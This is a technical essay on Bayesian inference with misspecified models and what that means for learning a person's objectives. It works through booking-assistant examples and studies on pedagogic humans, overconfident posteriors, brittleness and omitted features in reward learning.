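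All the players must share the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

If the players must also learn the rules of the game, a grain of truth is no longer enough to bring them to equilibrium. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always plays heads. Under its prior, each expects that any departure from its routine will probably lead to zero reward forever, so neither tries one and finds out otherwise. Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that agents using Thompson sampling approach equilibrium even in unknown games, because they keep exploring. Such an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts on it for a while and then draws again.

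### People who teach the learner

This problem is less severe in value inference when the person and the machine want the same thing. A traveller who wants good bookings benefits from being understood by her booking assistant, unlike a player in matching pennies, who benefits from being unpredictable. But the assistant still has to estimate how deeply she is reasoning about it, and if that estimate is wrong, its observation model will be too.

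*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two levels of such reasoning. A literal human simply pursues the objective, and a literal robot assumes she does. A pedagogic human chooses actions to teach the literal robot the objective, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is teaching.

In one of their examples, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that grass is forbidden and then sees her take the pavement. A robot that assumes she is literal raises this to 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, and a robot that assumes she is pedagogic raises it to 1. If she is pedagogic, the first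 robot is too cautious, but it can still learn more or ask. If she is literal and happened to take the pavement even though grass is allowed, the second robot is wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for any game in which human and robot share the same payoff U. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

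The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the human it assumes. The middle one holds because the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human when paired with the literal robot. A robot that wrongly assumes a literal human therefore never does worse than one that wrongly assumes a pedagogic human.

They conclude that the literal assumption is safer, but the ranking alone isn't enough to decide which robot to build. It compares outcomes with two different people, whereas a designer needs to know how much each mistake lowers the payoff with the same person. If the four payoffs were 10, 5, 4 and 3, wrongly assuming a literal human would lower the payoff by 5, and wrongly assuming a pedagogic one would lower it by only 1. The choice therefore depends on how large these losses are and how people behave.

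Milli and Dragan's evidence about behaviour comes from an earlier experiment with 60 participants recruited online. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points per tile, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point. In the literal condition, they received points only for their own moves. In the pedagogic condition, they also knew that another person would learn from their demonstration and that this person's points would be added to their own bonus. Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations to both robots and measured how often each identified the right reward function.

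The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot did better in simulations where the humans followed the pedagogic model exactly, so its worse results with real people came from how they differed from the model.

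One difference was that many participants in the pedagogic condition behaved literally. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of participants in the literal condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% were teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot in the simulation. The rest must come from human behavior that neither model captures.

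Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot's inferences by giving it a more accurate model of people, a mixture of the two models. The mixture predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also constructed a small dataset, with two objectives and three kinds of behaviour, in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at recovering objectives. That model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the other does, but gives the true objectives a joint probability of only 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other. Its advantage comes from predicting how often people do something that reveals their objective under either model, while the other model supports better inferences from the ambiguous behaviour. Choosing a human model by its predictive accuracy can therefore make value inference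 worse, even when the data include the true objectives needed to check the inferences.

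## Where beliefs settle when every hypothesis is wrong

In Milli and Dragan's small dataset, the model that predicted behaviour better was worse at recovering objectives. A Bayesian learner would favour that model, because it ranks hypotheses by how well they predict the data. When the true process is missing from the hypothesis class, beliefs tend to settle on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from it, which statisticians call the pseudo-true hypothesis. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) stresses that the fitting procedure estimates this hypothesis, and warns that this can be dangerous for someone who wanted to learn something else.

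### How the odds grow

Let p be the true distribution of the observations, and let q₁ and q₂ be the distributions that two hypotheses predict. After n independent observations, Bayes' rule gives

ln [ P(θ₁ | data) / P(θ₂ | data) ] = ln [ P(θ₁) / P(θ₂) ] + Σ ln [ q₁(xᵢ) / q₂(xᵢ) ]

Each observation adds one term to the sum. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches its expected value under p:

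E[ ln (q₁/q₂) ] = E[ ln (p/q₂) ] − E[ ln (p/q₁) ] = KL(p ‖ q₂) − KL(p ‖ q₁)

The log odds therefore grow in proportion to n, at a rate equal to the difference between the two divergences, so the odds grow exponentially. Because the rate depends only on this difference, the odds between two hypotheses that both fit badly can grow as fast as the odds between two that both fit well.

Suppose a booking assistant considers two hypotheses about a new traveller, "values speed" and "values price", and gives each a probability of 0.5. In fact she values quiet, and she takes the fast train with probability 0.6. She takes it 60 times in 100 journeys.

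| Hypothesis | Predicted share of fast trains | KL divergence from the truth | Where 60 lies relative to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values speed | 0.80 | 0.105 | 5.0 standard deviations below |
| Values price | 0.30 | 0.192 | 6.5 standard deviations above |

The log odds in favour of speed are 60 ln(0.8/0.3) + 40 ln(0.2/0.7), or about 8.7, which is 100 times the difference between the divergences. The assistant now favours "values speed" by about 6,200 to 1.

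Considered on its own, that hypothesis fits the same journeys badly. Someone who matched it would take the fast train 80 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and would have about a four-in-a-million chance of taking it 60 times or fewer. "Values price" fits even worse, but the assistant has to divide all its probability between the two. A test of fit would reject both, but Bayes' rule doesn't include such a test.

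The odds also don't show how well the winning hypothesis fits. A traveller who really matched "values speed" would take about 13 fast trains in 16 journeys, which gives odds of about 8,000 to 1. After 100 journeys by the quiet-seeker, the assistant is roughly as confident in "values speed" as it would be after 16 by a real speed-seeker.

The figure of 6,200 also depends heavily on luck. Swapping one slow journey for a fast one multiplies the odds by 9.3. In nearly a quarter of 100-journey records, the quiet-seeker would take the fast train 56 times or fewer, and the assistant would then favour "values price". Over 1,000 journeys, the chance that the assistant favours "values price" falls to about half a percent.

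### Conditions for the result

For a finite list of hypotheses, this derivation is nearly a complete proof. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives standard conditions: the observations are independent draws from one process, every hypothesis has positive prior probability and a finite divergence from the truth, and one hypothesis is closer to the truth than all the others.

The second condition excludes hypotheses that assign probability zero to something that happens. For example, if "values speed" meant always taking the fast train and "values price" meant never taking it, a traveller who took each train at least once would rule out both hypotheses, and Bayes' rule would then require the assistant to divide zero by zero.

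If two hypotheses tie for closest, the log odds between them wander at random, with no tendency to rise or fall. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives the example of a learner who considers only normal distributions with variance 1 and a mean of at least 1 or at most −1. If the true mean is 0, the hypotheses with means of 1 and −1 tie for closest. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) had already shown that, under certain conditions, the posterior probability concentrates on a set that may contain several hypotheses, and beliefs within this set need not converge.

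An infinite class needs further conditions. The law of large numbers applies to each hypothesis separately, but among infinitely many hypotheses some may fit any given sample by chance. Kleijn and van der Vaart therefore limit the complexity of the class, so that the data can rule out all the distant hypotheses together. They also require the prior to give enough probability to hypotheses that predict nearly as well as the pseudo-true one. Freedman's badly behaved priors fail the corresponding requirement for a correctly specified model. The two conditions also determine how quickly the posterior concentrates.

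For hypotheses with finitely many parameters, the conditions are easier to meet. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that the data can rule out distant hypotheses whenever the set of parameters is closed and bounded, the closest hypothesis is unique and the likelihood ratios vary continuously. The prior density must also be continuous and positive around the pseudo-true value. Even so, the posterior can fail to concentrate around the closest hypothesis, for example in the linear models studied in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014).

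*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2023) proves a version of the theorem for dependent data. This version requires the log-likelihood to be approximately quadratic near the pseudo-true value and clearly lower everywhere else.

### When the closest hypothesis is good enough

A learner with a wrong model can still answer a particular question correctly. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a learner that estimates how one quantity depends on another and assumes normally distributed errors. If the errors are not normal but average zero, the learner still finds the true relationship, provided that its hypothesis class contains that relationship and the errors are not too extreme.

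Koers and colleagues find something similar for models in which an unobserved random process generates the data. The exact likelihood can take too long to compute, so researchers often replace it with a Gaussian one that has the same mean and covariance. Under the paper's conditions, estimates of the parameters of interest still converge to the true values. The motivation comes from cosmology, where researchers need to know whether approximations like this one explain why estimates of the universe's expansion rate have error bars that do not overlap.

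These results depend on how well the model suits the question. Suppose the traveller rates a hotel after each stay. The hotel is worth 8 to her, and nine in ten of her ratings are close to 8, but one in ten is close to 0 because her train home was late. An assistant that assumes normal errors of fixed size settles on her average rating, about 7.2. If it assumes Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, it settles on the median, which is close to 8. Both assumptions are wrong, but only the second leads to roughly the right value.

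The normal model does worse because, as Jewson explains, the KL-closest hypothesis is sensitive to outliers. The logarithmic loss grows without limit as an observation's probability approaches zero. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 1, a rating 8 points from the estimate lowers the log-likelihood by 32 compared with a perfect prediction. With standard Laplace errors, it lowers it by only 8. The first assistant therefore lowers its estimate for all her stays to reduce the loss from a few.

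### The width of the posterior

When the unknown is a continuous quantity, such as the value of a hotel, the learner also needs to know how precise its estimate is. If the model is correct, the posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). This distribution is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, and its width matches how much that estimate varies from one dataset to another. An interval containing 95% of the posterior probability will therefore contain the true value in about 95% of datasets.

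Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that under misspecification the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, which now converges to the pseudo-true value. But its width no longer matches the real variation in the estimate:

Variance of the posterior ≈ V⁻¹ / n

Variance of the estimate across datasets ≈ V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

V is the curvature of the KL divergence at the pseudo-true value, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from that value. J is the variance of the score, the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to the parameter. The second expression is called the sandwich covariance because J lies between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is correct, J equals V and the two variances agree. Otherwise, they can differ substantially, as *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals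 via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) notes.

In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the learner estimates a mean and assumes the data have a standard deviation of 1, when the true value is σ. V is then 1 and J is σ². A 95% posterior interval extends 1.96/√n on each side of the estimate, but should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is one half, the learner is too cautious, and its interval contains the true mean in 99.99% of datasets. As σ grows, that share falls towards zero.

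The hotel ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the assistant assumes it is 1, its 95% intervals contain the long-run average rating in only about 59% of datasets. After 100 stays with an average rating of 7.2, its interval runs from about 7.0 to 7.4. The sandwich formula widens this to between 6.7 and 7.7, which is a valid interval for the average rating but still excludes 8, the hotel's value to her. *The Statistical Compass* notes more generally that a sandwich estimate can correct the variance even when the model is estimating a different quantity from the one the analyst wanted.

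The normal limit can fail when the prior excludes the truth. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, finds that the posterior needs a different scaling when the closest allowed value lies on the boundary of the prior's range. The narrow learner from the discussion of merging is an example, because it assumes that the share of fast trains is at most one half when the true share is 0.7. It becomes much more certain of a wrong value than a learner that allows every share becomes of the right one. After 100 journeys, 70 of them fast, the narrow learner's posterior lies on average only about 0.012 below one half, while the broad learner's is centred near the truth with a standard deviation of about 0.046.

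*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) questions whether a learner should settle on the pseudo-true value. Doing so requires the learner to keep assuming that its model is as nearly right as the data allow, even after finding it badly wrong. The paper shows that this convergence is fragile, and compares acting on such an estimate to what the economist Charles Manski calls "as-if optimization". It proposes confidence intervals that stay centred on the pseudo-true value but widen as evidence against the model grows. This seems better than the booking assistant's response, since bad predictions make the assistant less certain only if they narrow the gap between its hypotheses.

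### Good predictions and bad decisions

Even when the posterior settles on the closest hypothesis, as the theory predicts, that hypothesis may lead to a poor decision. Suppose the quiet-seeker takes the fast train 53 times in 100. The odds now favour "values price" by about 1,000 to 1, because that hypothesis is closer to the truth whenever her share of fast trains is below about 56%. An assistant that believes it will book her the slow train, which she would have chosen only 47% of the time. If it believed "values speed", it would match her choice 53% of the time. "Values speed" fits the data worse because it gives the fast train a probability of 80%, while "values price" gives the slow train only 70%, and the logarithmic loss is larger for a more confident mistake.

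The gap can be far larger for rare events. Owhadi and colleagues consider a learner that fits a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. If the true distribution has finite variance, the KL-closest Gaussian has the same mean and standard deviation. Under that Gaussian, the probability of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean is about two in a billion. The true probability can be as high as 1/36, the limit set by Chebyshev's inequality. A distribution on just three points reaches this limit, and the learner's estimate is then too small by a factor of about 14 million.

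Owhadi and colleagues admit that this case is "almost perversely extreme", since a moderate amount of data would reveal that the distribution was not Gaussian. They are more concerned about distributions that look Gaussian in the middle and have fatter tails, which are much harder to detect. Suppose 99% of values come from one Gaussian and 1% from another with the same mean and five times the standard deviation. The probability of a six-sigma value is then about 900,000 times what it would be under the closest single Gaussian. Yet a sample of 100 values has a better than one in three chance of containing none from the wider component.

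Such rare outcomes matter in the off-switch game, where the robot's reason to ask depends on the chance that its action would do harm. Suppose the value of a booking to the user follows this mixture, with a mean six standard deviations above zero. A robot that fits a single Gaussian estimates the chance of a harmful booking at one in a billion, but the true chance is about one in 1,100, so the robot sees almost no benefit in asking. More data will not change this if it keeps the Gaussian model, because its estimates of the mean and variance are already correct.

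## Overconfidence, inconsistency and brittleness in Bayesian statistics

In practice, the pseudo-true hypothesis may be barely closer to the truth than its rivals, or the hypothesis class may be very rich. In such cases, statisticians have found posteriors that put almost all their probability on an arbitrary hypothesis, posteriors that move away from the best hypothesis, and nearly identical models that lead to opposite conclusions. Their examples come mostly from genetics, economics and regression, so whether each problem matters for value inference depends on whether the conditions that produce it also hold there.

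### Certainty about equally wrong models

Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads 40% of the time, and that it lands heads 60% of the time. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, use this example to study hypotheses that are equally far from the truth. If the learner starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(60% heads | data) / P(40% heads | data) = 1.5^(heads − tails)

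The lead of heads over tails is a random walk, since each toss raises or lowers it by one with equal probability. It averages zero across data sets, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The lead shrinks as a share of all tosses, so the data look more and more like those of a fair coin. But the posterior depends on the absolute lead, and a lead of only 12 gives odds of 130 to 1.

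| Tosses | Typical lead of one side | Chance that neither hypothesis passes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

With a million tosses, the learner is almost always nearly certain, and it backs each hypothesis in half of the data sets.

An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near tie causes similar trouble for a long time. If the hypotheses are 42% and 60%, the learner eventually favors the first, which is closer to the truth. But after 1,000 tosses, it gives the worse hypothesis a probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets, and the chance of this mistake exceeds 1% at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. The problem disappears if both hypotheses err in the same direction, as 40% and 42% do.

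Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why biologists who infer evolutionary trees from DNA often get posterior probabilities near 100%, even when different models or different samples of species yield conflicting trees. In one simulation, the true tree for four species was only slightly better than its rivals, and the model wrongly assumed that every site in the DNA evolves at the same rate. With 1,000 sites, a wrong tree received a probability above 99% in 3.8% of data sets. That share rose to 16.6% with 10,000 sites and was still 9.7% with 100,000, before falling to zero with a million. A biologist who sequenced more DNA to resolve doubt could therefore have made a confident error more likely.

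Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same instability in published research. A well-known macroeconomics study compared nine versions of a model and gave one of them a probability of 0.99. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, one version had a probability above 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, but which version it was varied among five of the nine. In a study of brain scans, the original analysis conclusively supported one region as the place where speech signals entered a network, while some resamples conclusively supported another.

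They also derived how much the log odds vary between data sets when two regression models assume the same noise variance σ² and the true variance is σ*²:

Var(log odds) = σ*² ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / σ⁴ + σ*⁴ ‖H₁ − H₂‖² / (2σ⁴)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are each model's best approximation to the truth, and the second term measures the flexibility the models do not share. Overconfidence is therefore most likely when the models are very different, are flexible in different ways, and assume too little noise. Halving the assumed standard deviation multiplies the variance of the log odds by 16.

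These conditions could easily arise in value inference, because a designer may list only a few very different objectives and assume that people choose more consistently than they do. Suppose a traveller who wants quiet takes the fast train half the time, while "values speed" predicts 60% and "values price" predicts 40%. After 100 journeys, there is a 27% chance that the booking assistant is more than 99% sure of one of these two objectives. After 1,000 journeys, the chance is 73%, and for more than a quarter of pairs of such travellers, the assistant would be that sure of a different objective for each. With the flight values used earlier, the expected gain from asking is 4 at even odds but at most 0.1 once the assistant is that sure, so it would have much less reason to ask.

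Adding a fair coin to the list solves the coin example, so one could argue that the user is at fault for leaving out the true model. Yang and Zhu answer that three decades of work on evolutionary models have not removed the problem, and that extreme sensitivity to the model is undesirable in any method of inference. A less demanding fix is to fill the gap between the hypotheses. Oelrich and colleagues' result supports using a continuous family of models rather than a few widely separated ones. An assistant that allowed any balance between speed and price would conclude that the quiet-seeker weighs the two about equally. This would still be wrong, but the assistant would no longer choose between two extremes by chance. Another remedy, bagging, averages the posteriors from many resampled data sets.

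### A mixture that predicts better than its parts

In the coin example, no hypothesis was right and none was clearly best. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found that Bayesian inference can also fail when one hypothesis is clearly the best and has substantial prior probability. The experiments in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* use ordinary linear regression, which models a quantity y as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. The learner considers models with 0 to 50 inputs, all of which assume the noise has the same variance everywhere.

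The true relationship used only four inputs, each with a weight of 0.1. For about half of the data points, y followed this relationship with noise. For the other half, y and all the inputs were exactly zero. These zero points lie exactly on the correct regression line, so they seem likely to make learning easier. The model is wrong only in assuming constant noise. The hypothesis in the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth has the right four weights and also predicts y with the lowest squared error.

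On data with constant noise, Bayesian inference worked very well. When the data included the exact points, the posterior moved to models with far too many inputs, predicted y badly and underestimated its errors. It recovered only at much larger sample sizes, and needed even more data when the class allowed 100 inputs.

This is compatible with the earlier limit on how far a Bayesian learner's prediction loss can exceed that of any hypothesis in its class. In a version by the statistician Andrew Barron, the expected excess per observation is at most of order (log n)/n here. The reason is that the learner forecasts with a mixture of hypotheses, and a mixture can be closer to the truth than any of its parts. For instance, an equal mixture of "40% heads" and "60% heads" gives a fair coin the correct 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss.

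In the regression problem, each hypothesis assumes the same noise level at every point, although the true noise is zero at the origin and large elsewhere. Complicated models with low noise can agree near the origin and disagree elsewhere, so their mixture is narrow at the origin and wide away from it, like the true noise. Halving a forecast's width raises its log score by ln 2, or about 0.69, at each noiseless point. The mixture's score can improve in this way repeatedly while the weights of the individual models are badly wrong.

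Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a better log score corresponds to a shorter code for the data. It should almost never happen if the model is right. If the data come from a hypothesis θ, the ratio of the mixture's probability for the data to θ's has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality,

P(mixture beats θ by at least K in total log score) ≤ e^(−K)

In one run, the mixture was ahead of the best hypothesis by more than 30 after about 90 observations. Under the learner's own prior and model, a lead this large had a probability below one in ten trillion. Such hypercompression is therefore strong evidence of misspecification.

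The experiments used finite classes, in which the posterior eventually recovered, so they do not prove that it would stay wrong forever. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved permanent failure in a related but more artificial classification problem. The effect is smaller if the exact points have a little noise, and one recommended prior works well when half the points are exact but fails when the share is somewhat higher. Standard alternatives, such as choosing the number of inputs by cross-validation, also had severe problems. Rianne de Heide found similar overfitting in real data on temperatures in Seattle and air pollution in London. Grünwald and van Ommen propose a repair called SafeBayes, which gives the data less weight in the update.

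This failure needs more special conditions than polarisation does. It cannot occur if the class already contains every mixture of its members. For example, if an assistant estimates only the share of trips on which someone takes the fast train, and allows every possible share, its class contains all mixtures because the average of two shares is another share. A Boltzmann-rational model of many different choices generally does not contain all mixtures, since averaging the predictions of two reward functions may give predictions that no single reward function matches. People also make some choices almost without error and others erratically, while many models assume one level of reliability throughout. Because this resembles the uneven noise in the regression data, a flexible reward model might fit spurious preferences to account for uneven reliability, but the regression experiments show only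 that this risk is plausible.

### Nearly identical models with opposite conclusions

Whether a slightly wrong model leads to conclusions that are only slightly wrong depends on what "slightly" means.

Suppose an assistant measures, to the nearest millisecond, how long a traveller hesitates before choosing a train. Its two hypotheses, "save time" and "save money", both treat all 2,000 times up to two seconds as equally likely, so her hesitation should not favour either one. She takes 1.237 seconds. If "save money" is changed to give this exact time a probability of zero and spread the missing probability over the other times, the assistant becomes certain that she wants to save time, even though the total variation distance between the old and new versions is only 0.0005. Making the same change to "save time" instead would make the assistant certain that she wants to save money.

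Owhadi and colleagues proved that this can happen very generally, and called it brittleness. Their first theorem allows the distribution predicted by each hypothesis in a model to change by any distance up to α, measured in total variation or in the Prokhorov metric, which also counts slightly moving an outcome as a small change. The main condition is that the largest probability any hypothesis gives to a region of outcomes tends to zero as the region shrinks. Most models of continuous quantities satisfy this. Then, however small α is, if the measurements are precise enough, the altered models' posterior estimates can fall anywhere in the range that was possible under the original prior. This holds for any number of observations, whatever their values.

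A second theorem covers analysts who specify only finitely many features of their prior. For example, they might specify that the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, so its expected value is 0.5. After a single observation recorded to within a millionth, wherever it falls, the expected mean is above 0.9 under some priors that fit this description and below 0.1 under others.

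Both results depend on priors or models that someone could construct only after seeing the data. If a designer had removed a millisecond from "save money" in advance, the traveller would have had only a one in 2,000 chance of hitting that millisecond. Owhadi and colleagues reply that sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst case given the data, but they accept that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness. The theorems therefore show that closeness in total variation cannot guarantee a reliable conclusion, but not that a typical small error would overturn one.

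### Stability under another measure of error

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, reaches a more positive result by measuring changes to the observation model through the log-likelihood of the observed data. Let Z be the average likelihood under the prior, with the likelihood scaled so that its largest value is 1. If the altered likelihood does not exceed 1 either, the total variation distance between the two posteriors satisfies

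distance between posteriors ≤ (1/Z) × average change in log-likelihood

The average is over the prior. If the prior changes instead, the bound is 2/Z times the total variation distance between the two priors.

This is consistent with the brittleness theorems, because the two approaches use different measures of how small a change is. Removing the traveller's exact hesitation time from the "save money" hypothesis changes its log-likelihood by an infinite amount. In an example by Owhadi and colleagues, the altered model reduces the density around the observation by a factor of a billion for almost all hypotheses, which changes their log-likelihoods by about 20.7. Sprungk's bound gives no useful guarantee in either case. It is reassuring only to designers who can justify the probability their model gives to the data they observe, which is much harder than showing that the model is right about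 most outcomes.

The gap is less of a concern for learning from choices between a few options. Owhadi and colleagues note that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. Ruling out the fast train under "save time" would require changing a probability from 0.8 to zero, which is not a small change. The gap is more of a concern for response times, physical movements and long written answers, because any particular observation has a tiny probability.

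Small errors can still accumulate when there are few outcomes. Suppose that the probability assumed for each choice may be wrong by a factor of up to 1.1 under each of two objectives. If all the errors favour the same objective, they shift the log odds by up to 2 ln 1.1, or about 0.19, per choice. When "save time" is the true objective, its log odds against "save money" rise by 0.83 per choice, so it would still be favoured. But if two objectives predict the fast train with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79, the evidence adds only about 0.0003 per choice, and these errors could easily reverse the result.

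Owhadi and colleagues see a general conflict between learning and robustness. If every hypothesis gives the data the same probability, no prior can produce a misleading update, but nobody can learn from the data. In one of their examples, each hypothesis may give each observation a probability within a factor γ of a reference value. The highest posterior estimate that an allowed prior can produce rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)) after n observations. With γ = 1.1, it reaches 0.99 after 25 observations.

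Sprungk's bounds give similar cause for caution, because they become weaker as Z falls. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (Cvetković and Lie, 2025) adds lower bounds which show that sensitivity generally does increase as Z approaches zero. This happens even though data usually reduce the influence of the prior, because a small change to the prior can remove a hypothesis altogether.

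The sceptical assistant from the discussion of merging shows how large the effect can be. It gave "save time" a prior probability of 0.001 and, after 15 journeys, a posterior probability of 0.996. Deleting "save time" changes the prior by only 0.001 in total variation, but reduces that posterior probability to zero. If the objective had started with probability 0.3 and fitted the data best, Z could not have fallen below 0.3, and Sprungk's bound would have limited the amplification to a factor of about 7. A designer can cause this form of sensitivity just by leaving out an objective that seemed too unlikely to include, even without precise measurements or anyone having seen the data in advance.

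## Objectives missing from the hypothesis class

Designers sometimes delete an objective they know about because it seems unlikely. More often, nobody thought of the objective, or the hypothesis class has a form that cannot express it. More evidence cannot recover the objective in either of these last two cases, but they need different repairs.

### How a class comes to omit the truth

Many reward-learning systems describe each option by a list of features and assume that its value is a weighted sum of them. Even if the hypothesis class allows every possible set of weights, it omits the person's true objective if they care about something that is not on the list, such as quiet when the list contains only speed and price.

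A hypothesis class can also include every relevant feature and still exclude the true objective because it combines the features with the wrong formula. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants answers that are neither too long nor too short, with a shorter ideal length for summaries than for creative writing. A weighted sum of conciseness and task type cannot express this preference. If the weight on conciseness is positive, the shortest answer scores highest for every task.

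Some learners cannot represent a feature that the objective depends on. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tried to teach a simulated robot arm to avoid passing over a laptop while carrying an open cup, but not while carrying a closed one. They tested an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, which learns new features from human guidance but receives only the robot's state and the positions of objects. It learned the same feature for both cups, and more demonstrations could not have helped because its inputs were the same whether the cup was open or closed.

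*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts errors in hand-written rewards in a similar way. A reward can use the wrong quantities to measure a concept, measure the right quantities over too narrow a domain, or give the right quantities the wrong weights. A learner that considers every set of weights can correct the wrong weights, but not the other two errors.

Finally, the data may come from preferences that no single fixed reward function represents. Suppose two colleagues share a travel account and book equally often. One always takes a fast train and the other always takes a slow, quiet one, so each train gets half the bookings. A Boltzmann-rational model with one reward function fits this by giving the trains equal value. If the railway adds a second, identical fast train, the model predicts that each of the three trains will get a third of the bookings. But the quiet train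 would keep its half, and the fast trains would get a quarter each.

The model fails because it assumes that the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, point out that this assumption collapses everyone's preferences into one universal utility function. They prove that a richer model can be learned efficiently from people's choices of the best of three options. In the case of the shared account, the third option matters because the single reward function perfectly fits every choice between two of these trains.

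A learner may mispredict people's preferences even when it is told whose preferences it is observing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained models on judgements from two groups of simulated users, one judging answers by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness, and labelled every judgement with its group. When each group judged only its own kind of prompt, the models predicted how a group would judge the other kind with less than 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

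### A feature that stands in for another

Suppose a traveller's value for a journey is its speed plus twice its quietness. Both features are standardised, so that across her past journeys each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Faster trains have usually been quieter, with a correlation of 0.9. She rates each journey at exactly its value to her, and the booking assistant assumes that value is some weight times speed, plus random error in her ratings. As ratings accumulate, the assistant's estimate of the weight converges on

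w = Cov(value, speed) / Var(speed) = 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8

The correct weight on speed is only 1. The other 1.8 is the effect of quiet, which the assistant attributes to speed because the two were correlated. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

| Journey | Speed | Quiet | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and quiet | +2 | +1.8 | +5.6 | +5.6 |
| Fast, average noise | +2 | 0 | +5.6 | +2 |
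| Fast and loud | +2 | −2 | +5.6 | −2 |
| Average speed, quiet | 0 | +2 | 0 | +4 |

On journeys like the past ones, the assistant's predictions account for 91% of the variance in her ratings, with a typical error of 0.87. If speed and quiet are jointly normal, her ratings at any given speed are normally distributed around 2.8 times that speed. An assistant that also estimates the size of the errors then has a hypothesis that matches this distribution exactly, so no test on speeds and ratings alone could reveal that it has left out quiet.

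More ratings of this kind make matters worse. After 100 of them, the assistant estimates the value of the fast, loud journey at 5.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.17, although the true value is −2. Such a journey would almost never have appeared in the past, because its quietness is nearly nine standard deviations below what is normal at that speed. It could easily appear when a new operator opens a fast, noisy line. The assistant would then prefer it to a quiet train of average speed, even though the quiet train is worth 6 more to her.

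Because the assistant's hypothesis class omits quiet, more ratings will never correct its error. If the class included quiet, the assistant would eventually learn the right weights, although the correlation means that it would need about five times as many ratings as it would if the features were independent.

Slow learning can still cause problems. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models to predict which of two chatbot answers a simulated user would prefer. The user weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. The models received only the text, so they had to infer both qualities from it.

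| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on familiar data would hardly notice the problem. A high correlation is not unusual either, since it was 0.63 in the full dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that unlimited data would in principle solve this problem. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes a problem that unlimited data would not solve. Simulated people choose according to accurate features, and the learner fits their choices using distorted ones. In the paper's error bound, more data reduces the sampling error but leaves a bias that depends on the distortion.

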